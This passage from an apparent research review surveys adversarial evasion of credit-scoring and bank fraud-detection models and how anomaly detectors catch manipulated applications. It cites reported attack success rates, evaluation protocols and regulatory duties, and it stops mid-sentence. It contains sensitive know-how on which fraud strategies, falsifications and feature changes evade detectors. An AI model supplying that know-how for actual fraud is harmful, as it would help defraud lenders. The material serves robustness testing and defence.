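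The search needs so many queries that an outsider would struggle to repeat it. It also had no limit on the size of a change, and the altered records lay about 0.9 from their originals, nine times as far as PGD's. Because the bank's features are secret, other researchers can't judge how hard the 16 mutable ones would be to change. The 8.45% is best read as what the bank's own testers could find in the model before they retrained it.

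### A live fraud system

Cartella and colleagues tested their attacks on a fraud system in production. They altered 44 fraudulent transactions until a surrogate model accepted them, then submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than their original versions and accepted six without a human check, a success rate of 13.6%.

The figure is rough because there were only 44 attempts, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 27%. Cartella and colleagues kept the use case and the amounts confidential, so the value of the six approvals is unknown.

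On German Credit, where the attacker could query the target model directly, the same attacks flipped all 82 correctly rejected applications. Losing that direct access probably explains part of the gap between this 100% success rate and the 13.6% against the fraud system, but differences in the data and models may also contribute. A lender can't assume that its own model will resist transferred attacks as well as the fraud system did, because the tree models that Simonetto and colleagues trained on Lending Club loans were less resistant.

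### Six detectors and a bank's own transactions

In a larger test from 2020, *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues measured what an attacker could steal after taking over a customer's online account. Using two sets of real transactions from one banking group, they trained six detectors on payments from October 2014 to January 2015 and attacked them with payments placed in February. The banking group already used one of the detectors, Banksealer. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transactions, because that is about as many as a bank's staff can check.

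The attacker could see a month of the victim's payments and choose the amount and time of each fraudulent one. In the black-box version, the attacker knew nothing about the detector but had an older dataset from the same bank. They trained a surrogate model on it and submitted only the payments that the surrogate passed. Because the attacker chose actual payments and the bank's software computed the features from them, the attack didn't need to turn altered features back into actions.

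The table compares two of the three strategies. In one, the attacker tries to make 20 payments of €2,500 per victim, and in the other, five payments of €15,000. The attacker aims for 1,600 frauds in total with each strategy.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasion, €2,500 payments | Evasion, €15,000 payments | Victims with a detected fraud, €2,500 | Victims with a detected fraud, €15,000 |
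|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 62% | 93% | 68% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 88% | 44% | 22% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80% | 87% | 69% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 5% |
| Autoencoder with random forest | 10.3% | 54% | 84% | 100% | 36% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 95% | 75% | 6% | 26% |

The column of ordinary frauds shows how each model performed when no one was trying to evade it. Banksealer already missed most frauds, so its 95% evasion rate has little to do with the attack. The random forest normally missed about one fraud in 26, and the attack raised that to more than three in five. But an attacker who makes many payments needs all of them to get through. With the smaller payments, the random forest caught at least one fraud against 93% of victims, and the autoencoder with random forest did so for every victim. With the larger payments,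 the random forest caught the most attackers, at 68%.

Knowing how the detector computed its features did not consistently help the attacker. The neural network missed 85%, 89% and 88% of the submitted frauds under the three strategies in the black-box attack, and 88%, 85% and 93% when the attacker also had this knowledge.

Attackers with full knowledge evaded every detector 100% of the time, but only because they had an exact copy of the detector and submitted nothing that the copy flagged. The share of intended frauds that passed this check is more informative. With the €2,500 payments, 39.3% passed against the random forest and 99.5% against logistic regression, corresponding to losses of about €1.6 million and €4.0 million.

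Carminati and colleagues designed the synthetic frauds with the bank's experts because their data contained only legitimate payments. Both datasets also came from the same group, which made it easier for the surrogate to approximate the target model than it would be for an attacker with another bank's data.

### Small changes to Lending Club grades

Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, found that an average change of 1.3% per feature made a model misclassify 95% of loan applications. They used 421,095 applications to Lending Club from 2015. Lending Club's own model was not available, so they trained a neural network to predict the platform's grade, from A (lowest interest rate) to G (highest), and tested that instead.

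The 95% figure counts any change of grade as an error, including a change to a worse one, so it doesn't measure how many applicants could get a cheaper loan. Sarkar and colleagues print an example in which a loan moves from A to B, which would raise the borrower's interest rate. With seven grades, many applications also lie close to a border between grades. The attacks could change all 44 continuous features, including the credit score, which a borrower can't edit, with no check on whether the resulting application was possible.

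One of Sarkar and colleagues' attacks is closer to what an applicant might do, because it changes only the ratio of loan to income and doesn't need the model's gradient. It was weaker than the best gradient attack but still changed many grades, and the researchers point out that rounding the loan or income figure on the form could have a similar effect. This is good evidence that the network was sensitive to a self-reported figure, but it doesn't establish how often a borrower could profit from that.

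### The same model under three protocols

*FraudBench*, published in August 2026, turns these differences in counting into the subject of an experiment. Zeng and colleagues keep the data, the model, the attack and the budget fixed, and change only how the test treats constraints and immutable features. They use four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Share of fraud or default | Constraints the test can check |
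|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (card payments) | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the columns are scrambled |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club (loans) | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, inequalities between columns, valid terms |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories, ranges |

Under Protocol A, the attack ignores all constraints. Protocol B runs the same attack and then discards the impossible records. Protocol C, which has two versions, builds the constraints into the attack. C1 repairs the record after every step by recomputing the instalment on Lending Club or restoring a single valid category on the card data. C2 does the same and freezes the features the attacker can't change.

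The next table shows how the gradient attack CAPGD performed against an undefended neural network, averaged over three runs. Feasible flips here include changes in both directions, so they also count good borrowers whom the model now rejects. PR-AUC measures how well the model ranks bad cases above good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad cases in the data.

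| Dataset | Protocol | Feasible flips | Share of flips that were feasible | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | No attack | | | 0.308 |
| | A, no constraints | 3.7 | 0.1% | 0.105 |
| | B, filter afterwards | 3.7 | 100% | 0.306 |
| | C1, repair | 2,071.0 | 73.2% | 0.105 |
| | C2, repair and freeze | 2,832.3 | 100% | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | No attack | | | 0.433 |
| | A, no constraints | 0 | 0% | 0.075 |
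| | B, filter afterwards | 0 | | 0.433 |
| | C1, repair | 93.7 | 47.4% | 0.079 |
| | C2, repair and freeze | 4.3 | 100% | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | No attack | | | 0.626 |
| | A, no constraints | 0 | 0% | 0.005 |
| | B, filter afterwards | 0 | | 0.626 |
| | C1, repair | 17.0 | 100% | 0.440 |
| | C2, repair and freeze | 13.0 | 100% | 0.501 |

On CCFD, where the test has no constraints to check, A and B give identical results, as they should.

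The Lending Club model has more than 2,800 feasible flips under C2, but a lender that tested it under Protocol B would find fewer than four and might conclude that it was safe. Filtering shows only how rarely an attack that ignores the links between features happens to produce a possible record. Changing the instalment, amount, rate and term independently will nearly always break the instalment formula.

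#### Why freezing features helps on one dataset and hurts on another

C2 gives the attacker fewer options than C1, yet feasible flips rose on Lending Club while falling on IEEE-CIS. On Lending Club, the total number of flips, feasible or not, barely changed, so the increase came from a larger share being feasible. C1 produced 2,071.0 feasible flips there, or 73.2% of all flips, which implies a total of about 2,830, compared with 2,832 under C2. On IEEE-CIS, the total fell from about 198 to about 4.

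Freezing features therefore barely reduced the attack's success on Lending Club. The model relies heavily on features a borrower can influence, such as the loan amount and stated income, and changing these was enough to alter the same number of decisions. Freezing did eliminate the remaining feasibility violations, probably because C2 freezes credit-bureau fields such as the numbers of open and total accounts. C1 repairs only the instalment, so the attack can still push the number of open accounts above the total.

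On IEEE-CIS, the network draws most of its information from columns the attacker can't change. When those columns were frozen, the attack rarely worked, though the few records that did flip the model's decision were all feasible. Zeng and colleagues conclude that feasibility and the attacker's capability need to be measured separately, and the totals support this. Freezing features removes impossible records but also successful ones, and the balance depends on how much the model relies on features the attacker controls.

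The count of 4.3 offers little reassurance to anyone who runs a fraud model on similar data. Zeng and colleagues call their choice of frozen features conservative, and the attack could change each value by at most 0.1. A card type stored as 0s and 1s can't switch to another type within that limit, so the attack never tried a different card, email domain or device. Kireev and colleagues allowed those changes on the same dataset, and their attack succeeded on 45% to 68% of transactions, depending on the cost limit. The two tests also used different models, but the comparison suggests that the 0.1 limit is a large part of why the count was low.

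#### What the benchmark leaves open for tree models

CAPGD needs a gradient, so none of the figures above apply to XGBoost, a kind of model many lenders use. Zeng and colleagues attacked it with the Square Attack instead, but only under Protocols A and B. Even so, the choice of protocol can affect which model a lender picks. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the best PR-AUC of three models under Protocol A (0.109) and XGBoost had the worst (0.037). Under Protocol B, XGBoost had the best (0.548) and the neural network the worst (0.432).

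Protocol B's ranking may have little to do with robustness, though. CAPGD produced no possible records against the neural network on IEEE-CIS, yet the PR-AUC under Protocol B is 0.433, the same as without an attack. After filtering, Protocol B seems to have scored the unattacked data. If the same happened with the Square Attack, the lender would be choosing the model that performs best when nobody is attacking it. The benchmark lacks a constraint-aware comparison of tree models.

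### A money measure that points the wrong way

In the preprint *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) used projected gradient descent (PGD) to attack a neural network trained on credit-default data, changing each rescaled feature by up to 0.05. The chance that the model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random good borrower fell from 0.735 to 0.658, and the expected loss on the portfolio rose by about 5%.

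Expected loss here is the sum, over all loans, of

probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed

If the probability comes from the attacked model, as it seems to, the result is hard to interpret. Baviskar's attack makes the model wrong in either direction, so it also raises the scores of good borrowers, and most borrowers are good. Baviskar reports that the model overestimated default among its high scores during the attack, which fits this reading. An applicant who lies to get a loan instead lowers their score, which would reduce the calculated loss while increasing the money the lender really stands to lose.

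Another weakness of the paper is that its limits on what an attacker can do mostly apply to one feature at a time. Its formula for the best threshold also swaps the two costs. For a lender whose defaults cost four times what a repaid loan earns, the formula gives 0.80 instead of 0.20. Baviskar chose thresholds in the experiments by trying many values, so this mistake may not have affected the results. Still, the 5% is not an estimate of what fraudsters could take.

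### Reading and reporting a test

The bank study's 8.45% result is a share of correctly rejected requests, which made up 15.4% of the test set, so it equals about 1.3% of all requests. Comparing one study's share of rejections with another's share of all applications is therefore misleading. The attacks with 17% to 80% success started from all correctly judged requests, including approvals, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with CoEvA2's either.

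*FraudBench* reports counts, which are harder to interpret than rates. It reports 2,832 flips, and its sampling steps imply a test set of about 26,800 Lending Club loans, so the rate would be about 11% if the attack ran on all of them. The average evasion rates in Carminati and colleagues' study are also hard to interpret, because a customer with one attempted fraud has the same weight as a customer with twenty. For the random forest and the smaller payments, the loss estimated from these averages is about €1.5 million, but the actual total was €0.65 million.

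An attack's success rate means little unless the limit on the attack is also reported, and results at one limit are rarely enough. In Baviskar's test, the model's ranking score fell from 0.735 to about 0.71 with an attack budget of 0.01 and to about 0.56 with a budget of 0.10. Testers can report results across a range of budgets as a curve, preferably with the attacker's costs on the horizontal axis. The number of queries also belongs in the report, because it largely determines whether an outsider could run the attack.

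Testers should also check an attack's settings before they take its failure as evidence that a model is robust. When Cartella and colleagues ran standard attack software on German Credit without changes, it didn't reverse the model's decision on any of the 82 applications. The software was set to stop once a score fell below 0.5, as if that meant approval, but the model's real threshold was 0.192. After they corrected this, every attack succeeded on every application.

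To measure wrong approvals, a tester should start with a random sample of the applications that the model correctly rejects. Choosing only those just above the threshold would inflate the result. Larger samples also give more precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the bank's 4,000 requests runs from about 7.6% to 9.3%, which is much narrower than the interval for Cartella's 44 transactions. Precision is harder to achieve when fraud is rare. The CCFD test set in *FraudBench* contains only about ten frauds, and the PR-AUC without an attack averaged 0.683 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.19, so a lender can learn very little from the average.

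Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting five numbers together: PR-AUC before the attack, PR-AUC during it, the share of all altered records that are feasible, the number of feasible flips, and the share of flips that are feasible. PR-AUC is not enough on its own because it can fall sharply without any feasible flips, as it did on Sparkov under Protocol A, where it dropped from 0.626 to 0.005.

The ranking score can also exaggerate a real weakness. On Lending Club, 0.105 is close to the lowest possible value when 20% of loans default, and it means the model ranks almost every defaulted loan as safer than almost every repaid one. Because the attack increases the model's error on both good and bad loans, some of the drop comes from making good borrowers look risky, which no applicant would want. A lender interested in wrong approvals should therefore add a sixth number, the feasible flips that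 turn a correct rejection into an approval.

AURORA, the testing tool from Silva and colleagues, reports both a misclassification rate, which counts every changed prediction, and an attack success rate, which counts only changes to the class the attacker wants. It also gives one result averaged over all attacks and one for the most effective attack. The result for the most effective attack is more useful for judging exploitability, because a fraudster will use whatever works, and because adding a few weak attacks to the test would make the model look more robust on average.

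AURORA's adjustment for unrealistic records is less suited to lending. A record within a set distance of the original counts in full. Beyond that distance, its weight shrinks, reaching a tenth at twice the distance before any penalties, but never falls to zero. The penalty for invalid categories applies only beyond the set distance, so an impossible application close to the original can count as a full success, although a lender would want it to count for nothing.

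The random forest in Carminati's test missed 63% of frauds when the payments were small and 62% when they were large. The attacker stole €0.65 million of a possible €4 million with the small payments, and €8.1 million of a possible €24 million with the large ones. The evasion rate alone would not have shown this twelvefold difference in losses. For credit, a simple version of this measure is to multiply the amount of each wrongly approved loan by the share the lender expects to lose on it, add up the results, and report the total beside the number of applications tested.

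In the bank study, the search turned 8.45% of a random sample of 4,000 correctly rejected requests into approved overdrafts above 1,000 currency units. This rate assumes an attacker who can change up to 16 features, with no limit on how far the altered request is from the original, and can obtain about 200,000 scores per request.

### What the law and supervisors ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, systems must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these inputs, data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks and prescribes no particular test, so providers have to justify their own choice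 of attacker, budget and metric.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A bank may therefore have a duty under Article 15 for its loan model and none for the fraud detector that screens the same customer. The duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

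In its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks to test how a model behaves over a range of inputs, identify where it becomes unreliable, and have it critically reviewed by people independent enough to challenge it. The guidance did not mention adversarial examples, but searching for feasible input changes that flip a model's decision fits both requests well. A bank should check whether its supervisors have since revised or replaced the guidance before relying on it.

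## How well do anomaly detectors recognise manipulated applications?

An anomaly detector learns what past applications look like and scores each new one by how far it departs from them. The lender sets a threshold and holds back every application that scores above it. The detector needs no labelled examples of manipulation, which suits lenders because they seldom know which past applications contained lies. However, it measures only how unusual an application is, so it can flag truthful applications that are unusual and miss false ones that look ordinary.

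The detection rates in this section are optimistic because the attacks do not take the detector into account. An attacker who plans around the detector will be harder to catch.

### Four ways to measure how unusual a record is

Researchers have built many neural detectors since isolation forest, local outlier factor and one-class support vector machine (SVM) were introduced, but *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still lists all three among the competitive baselines for tabular data.

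An isolation forest builds many trees from random samples of past records. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the sample at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest, and repeats until every record is alone. Unusual records end up alone after few splits. If one applicant in a sample states an income of 100 million and nobody else states more than 200,000, a first split on income has a 99.8% chance of separating that applicant from everyone else. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nowhere to Hide*, give the score as

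s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n and H(k) ≈ ln k + 0.5772

Here h(x) is the number of splits on the path to record x in one tree, E is the average over all trees, n is the number of records per tree, and c(n) is the expected path length for an ordinary record. With 256 records per tree, c(n) is 10.24. A record's score is 0.5 if it takes 10.24 splits on average, 0.76 if it takes 4, and 0.44 if it takes 12.

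The local outlier factor compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. In simplified form, it is

(average density around the record's k nearest neighbours) / (density around the record)

where density is 1 divided by the average distance to the k nearest records. If the neighbours lie 0.02 from one another and the new record lies 0.10 from them, the densities are 50 and 10, and the factor is 5. Ordinary records have a factor near 1. The same gap can be suspicious beside a tight cluster of salaried applicants and normal among the self-employed, whose records vary more.

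A one-class SVM draws a boundary round most of the past records. It computes

Σ α_i K(x, x_i) − ρ

where K is a similarity that usually shrinks from 1 towards 0 as x moves away from the past record x_i. Training chooses the weights α_i and the offset ρ so that only a small share of past records falls outside the boundary, where the result is negative. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, note that training time grows with between the square and the cube of the number of records. Ten times the data can therefore take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

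An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and rebuilds it. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt record. Itzhakev and colleagues flag any record whose error exceeds the average for honest records by more than two standard deviations. If the instalment in the toy application is lowered from 664.29 to 450, a network that has learned how amount, rate and term determine the instalment would rebuild a value near 664. On a scale where 2,000 counts as 1, the gap is 0.107 and the squared error is 0.0115. If the errors for honest records average 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.002, the threshold is 0.006 and the detector flags the record. An isolation forest would probably miss it, because an instalment of 450, an amount of 20,000 and a term of 36 months are all common values and each split uses only one feature.

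### Detectors that read the scoring model

A second group of detectors uses the scoring model's internal processing of a record. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) proposed the OC-score for models made of many trees. It uses a record's output configuration, which is the list of leaves the record reaches, one in each tree. A model has far more possible output configurations than training records. On a California housing dataset of about 20,600 records, an XGBoost model with only eight small trees had 385,214 possible configurations.

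To compute the OC-score, the lender first collects the leaf lists of training records that the model classified correctly. Then

OC-score(x) = the smallest number of trees in which x and a reference record with the same decision reach different leaves

When a model of 100 trees approves an altered application, the OC-score is the number of trees in which that application reaches a different leaf from the most similar correctly approved one. If the two share a leaf in 62 trees, the score is 38. That score is suspicious if honest approvals usually differ from their closest match in about ten trees.

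The method relies on flipped decisions producing a mixture of leaves that honest applicants rarely show. To flip a rejection, the altered values must reach approving leaves in enough trees, while the unaltered values still lead to leaves typical of a rejected applicant. Devos and colleagues found that adversarial changes moved records into many more new leaves than random changes of the same size to the same number of features. The difference was smaller on data with few features, which may matter for a lender with a short application form.

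Itzhakev and colleagues use SHAP values, which divide a model's score into contributions from each feature. For each class, they record the lowest and highest contribution of each feature in the training data. They flag a new record if any contribution falls outside the range for the class the model assigns it. An altered application that the model approves is therefore compared only with approved applicants. This makes sense for lending because a record that is ordinary among rejected applicants can be unusual among approved ones.

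The more features such a check covers, the more false alarms it can raise. A new honest record has about a 2 in 10,001 chance of falling outside the range of 10,000 earlier records on one feature, or roughly 1% across 50 features. With 400 earlier records and 115 features, which is close to the size of the smaller class in one of the datasets Itzhakev and colleagues used, an honest record would fall outside about 0.57 ranges on average. Ties between values would lower that figure, but a lender should measure it before trusting the check.

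Baviskar suggests SHAP values as an early warning on credit data, because the explanations often changed before the model's ranking got worse. The measure compares the explanations for an altered record and its original. A tester has both records, but a lender receives only the altered one, so it can't use the measure to screen applicants.

Liu and colleagues feed the scoring model both the original input and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and treat a large difference between the two outputs as a warning. If the reconstruction moved the toy applicant's false income of 60,000 back towards 40,000, p would rise and reveal the manipulation. They tested this on images, and it would work on a loan application only if the lower income could be inferred from the other columns.

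### Why consistency matters more than size

A detector can recognise a lie only if the lie conflicts with something else in the record. Imagine that a lender also sees the monthly deposits into an applicant's account, and that income and deposits have a correlation of 0.9. Let a and b be the applicant's income and deposits, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. A standard measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

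d² = (a² − 2 × 0.9ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²)

If both features follow bell curves, a threshold of 5.99 flags 5% of honest applicants.

| Application | Income | Deposits | d² | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True record | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| False income, true deposits | 1.5 | −0.5 | 20.3 | Yes |
| False income, deposits to match | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | No |

The third record is further from the true values than the second but looks much more ordinary. PGD tends to produce records like the second, because it moves each feature in whichever direction lowers p and ignores how features vary together. Attacks that preserve correlations produce records like the third. For complicated relations, Itzhakev and colleagues train a regression model to predict a dependent feature from the others, then reset that feature to the predicted value after each change.

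Without the deposits column, nothing in the record contradicts the false income. The toy application with a falsely stated income of 60,000 is identical to an honest one, so every detector that uses only the record gives both the same score. Adding a column that varies with income and that the applicant can't change would help more than using a better detector.

A check against exact rules can catch impossible records without an anomaly detector. When Zeng and colleagues filtered out the impossible records from an unconstrained attack on a Lending Club model, an average of only 3.7 flips remained. Such a filter never flags an honest application that satisfies the rules. If a test includes impossible records, the detector therefore gets credit for catching attacks that the rule check would have stopped anyway.

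### Small changes to tree models

In 2022, Devos and colleagues tested the OC-score on eight datasets, none of them financial. They trained XGBoost, ordinary random forests, and GROOT, a type of random forest designed to resist attacks. For each test, they altered 500 correctly classified records and usually mixed them with 2,500 unaltered ones. In one of the three altered sets, they changed each record by the smallest amount that flips the decision. The other two sets allowed changes of up to two and five times the median of those amounts.

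The OC-score ranked altered records above unaltered ones more reliably than the other methods overall, and its performance stayed stable as the changes grew. Isolation forest and local outlier factor did poorly in most settings. They improved with the largest changes on three datasets, where the altered records started to fall outside the range of the training data.

The detectors' poor results are unsurprising given how small the changes were. The median smallest change for XGBoost was between 0.0014 and 0.032 of a feature's range. On the toy income scale of 0 to 200,000, that is 280 to 6,400. Liu and colleagues cite a similar effect in images, where an earlier detector caught every altered picture at one attack strength but only 3% at half that strength.

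In lending, the easiest applications to flip are therefore probably also the hardest to detect. An applicant who earns 55,000 but otherwise matches the toy applicant has a p of 0.209 and needs to overstate that income by only 7%.

A simpler check flags records close to the decision threshold. It worked well against the smallest changes, which by design barely cross the threshold, but an attacker who makes larger changes escapes it. The check scores each record from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when it is undecided. On one dataset, the average score was 0.68 for the smallest changes and 0.008 for the largest. Genuine records averaged 0.017, so the check rated them, on average, as more suspicious than the records with the largest changes.

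### Different attacks on the same models

Itzhakev and colleagues measured detection separately for several kinds of attack on four tree-based models, using data on Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video transmissions. Two of the attacks, HopSkipJump and the boundary attack, query the model repeatedly. The boundary attack starts far from the seed and works back towards it by trial and error. The other attacks use a surrogate neural network to build altered records and submit each record once. These transfer attacks change a few features at a time together with a correlated feature, and choose the features either at random or by their importance to the model.

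The table gives the share of successful attacks that an isolation forest flagged.

| Attack | Queries per record | Twitter users | Intensive care | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | about 275 to 60,000 | 100% | 95–97% | at most 20–25% |
| HopSkipJump | about 16,000 to 122,000 | about 50% on two models, less on two | 20–30% | slightly below boundary |
| Transfer, random features | 1 | 14–29% | 50–65% | close to 0% |
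| Transfer, important features | 1 | at most 20% | below 30% | close to 0% |
| False alarms on honest records | | 0.73% and 4.99% | 3.06% and 3.58% | 0.07% and 1.45% |

The last row has two figures per dataset because each class had its own detector. The strict thresholds on the video data probably partly explain why detection was low there.

The attack that was easiest to detect was also the least coherent. On the Twitter data, the query attacks changed about 103 of 115 features, while the transfer attacks changed about seven. On the intensive-care data, the two kinds of transfer attack differ only in how they select features, and the isolation forest detected the one that selects them at random much more easily. The detectors also flagged some records that were very close to their originals, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the results.

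The autoencoder generally did worse than the isolation forest, flagging 50% of boundary attacks on the Twitter data and 50% to 78% on the intensive-care data. Its design may partly explain this. Its middle layer had 64 units, but the video data have only 23 features, so the network did not need to compress those records and could learn to copy almost any input. These results are therefore weak evidence against autoencoders in general.

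The autoencoder reached 50% on the Twitter data by flagging the altered records from one class and none from the other. A lender concerned only with wrong approvals could face either result, so it needs the detection rate for applications altered to turn a rejection into an approval.

The SHAP check caught some attacks that the other detectors missed. For one transfer attack on the video data, it flagged 90.3%, while the isolation forest and autoencoder flagged almost none. On the intensive-care data, it mostly flagged under 10%. Comparing records only with their assigned class often raised detection, in one case from 0% to 87.6%. Part of this improvement may come from a stricter threshold, because a range drawn from one class can't be wider than a range drawn from both. The one-class range should therefore flag more honest records too.

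### Tests on credit and fraud data

There is little direct evidence on loan applications. He et al. tested whether altered records from six datasets, including German Credit, were outliers. They compared PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every feature in one step, and with three attacks that move a record inside the latent space of a VAE. The table shows the percentage of altered records classed as outliers when the target was a neural network. It omits DeltaZ, one of the three latent-space attacks, which works only on data with two classes.

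| Dataset | Features | FGSM | PGD | PGD in latent space | He and colleagues' latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 19 | 78.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Adult (income) | 12 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 16.5 |
| Phishing | 86 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.4 | 17.8 |
| Electricity prices | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 46.3 | 36.1 |

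With the same budget per feature, FGSM's outlier rate ranges from 0% to 100% across datasets. One likely reason is that many small changes add up, so a record with more features can move further in total. The two datasets with rates of 100% have the most features. A lender can't assume that a detection rate measured on other data will hold for its own.

On German Credit, with only 152 test records, two gradient attacks with the same budget gave outlier rates of 78.0% and 21.3%. The 0.0% rate for the team's own attack means little because the attack seldom succeeded on those loans and the outlier test favours it. The Adult results show that working in latent space isn't enough to avoid being flagged. PGD produced as many outliers in latent space as it did on the raw features, while the attack that penalises long moves produced far fewer.

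*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tests a fraud detector on networks of linked accounts, which carry more information than a single application. Its main lesson for lenders is that a detector can get worse if the past applications it is trained on, which the lender assumes are honest, include undiscovered fraud. On one dataset, XBlock, the detector caught 80.5% of one camouflage attack after training on clean data and 39.0% after fraud made up 10% of the training pool. False alarms also fell, from 4.6% to 2.7%, which suggests that the fraud had raised the threshold. At the dataset's natural level of 0.8% fraud, detection did not fall, and on the other dataset even 10% made little difference. Contamination therefore looks like a serious problem only where fraud is common.

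### What one flag is worth

Detection and false-alarm rates describe two separate groups, and a lender sees them mixed together. Of 100,000 applications, let 1% be manipulated. A detector that catches 80% of these and raises false alarms on 5% of honest applications flags

- 1,000 × 80% = 800 manipulated applications,
- 99,000 × 5% = 4,950 honest ones.

That makes 5,750 flags, of which 14% are right. In general, if π is the share of manipulated applications, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

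πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

The next table keeps the same detector and changes only the share of manipulated applications. The second row matches the usual mix in the tests by Devos and colleagues, and the last uses the fraud rate in the *FraudBench* card data.

| Manipulated applications | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 16.7% | 13,333 | 4,167 | 76% |
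| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.17% | 136 | 4,992 | 3% |

If 1% of applications are manipulated, the detector would have to catch 80% of them while keeping false alarms to about 0.8% of genuine applications for half its flags to be right. Staff time also limits how many flags can be checked. This detector flags 5.75% of applications, while staff in Carminati and colleagues' banking study could check 1% of transactions.

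The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the usual summary of a detector's quality, doesn't reflect any of this. It is the chance that a random manipulated record gets a higher anomaly score than a random honest one, so it doesn't depend on how common manipulation is. When Devos and colleagues varied the number of honest records per altered record from one to ten, the AUC hardly changed. The AUC also averages over thresholds that no lender could use in practice. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, the AUC stayed at 0.99 on XBlock while detection of the camouflage attack fell to 39.0%.

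### From detection to exploitability

Average detection rates can be misleading when a test set contains equal numbers of easily detected and hard-to-detect attacks, because a real attacker can choose the latter. In the Twitter experiment, the isolation forest caught every boundary attack, which needs hundreds of queries or more. An outsider would more plausibly use a transfer attack, which needs one query. The most effective transfer attack flipped 85.7% of a gradient-boosting model's decisions, and the isolation forest flagged at most 20% of those successful attacks. Roughly 69% or more of attempts therefore got past both the model and the detector.

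That figure comes closer to measuring exploitability than either rate alone, although it probably overstates what an outsider could do. Itzhakev and colleagues trained the surrogate on the same kind and amount of data as the target, and attacked only records that both models had classified correctly. A lender would also need to know what each undetected approval is worth. A detector that catches 80% of manipulated applications but misses the largest loans could fail to prevent most of the losses.

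### Who bears the false alarms

Most of the 4,950 false alarms come from applicants whose records are true but uncommon. Someone who has recently moved to the country may have a high salary and almost no credit history. A self-employed applicant's income may vary from month to month, and a person who has just inherited money may have far more savings than their pay would suggest.

An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of applicants. A rate of 5% could mean 3% for nine in ten applicants and 23% for the rest. In the Twitter data, the autoencoder flagged 0.73% of honest records in the larger class and 4.99% in the smaller one, almost seven times the rate. Published rates may also be too low, because researchers often clean their data first. Itzhakev and colleagues removed outliers before their experiments, which a lender can't do with unusual applicants.

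Making detectors more sensitive can add to the burden. *ROAST* (2026), a study of medical data, finds that natural differences between patients can hide attacks. Its method concentrates training on patients with more regular measurements and adds examples of attacks on them. This raised the share of attacks detected by 16.2% in the black-box setting and largely preserved the share of flags that were correct. A lender that did the same would leave the applicants whose data vary most out of its definition of normal, and should check whether it wrongly flags them more often.

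The harm from a false alarm depends on what the lender does next. If each of the 5,750 flagged applicants is asking for the toy loan of 20,000, automatic rejection prevents at most 16.0 million in losses on the 800 manipulated applications. If the honest applicants would all have qualified and repaid, the lender also gives up 19.4 million in interest, before funding costs. Asking every flagged applicant for a payslip instead costs 287,500, assuming 50 per case. The honest applicants then face a delay and some paperwork but can still get the loan.

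A lender that automatically rejects flagged applicants also doesn't find out which of them were honest, because they never produce a repayment record. If it later retrains the detector on the loans it did make, applicants similar to the honest ones it rejected will be rarer in the data, so the detector will be more likely to flag them.

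## Does a detector still help when the attacker takes it into account?

The attackers in the previous section tried to fool the scoring model and mostly ignored the detector, but a lender can't rely on attackers doing that. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker designs using knowledge of a defence, after every detail of that defence has been fixed. A lender has to test against adaptive attacks to find out how well its detector works.

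### The detector as one more condition

Let s(x) be the anomaly score of a record and t the alarm threshold. The attacker now needs a record x that meets three conditions:

- the scoring model approves x,
- x obeys the domain constraints and differs from the seed only in mutable features,
- s(x) < t.

Only the last condition is new. It can take options away from the attacker but can't add any, and its effect depends on which options it removes. If u(x) is the attacker's gain minus cost, as before, then

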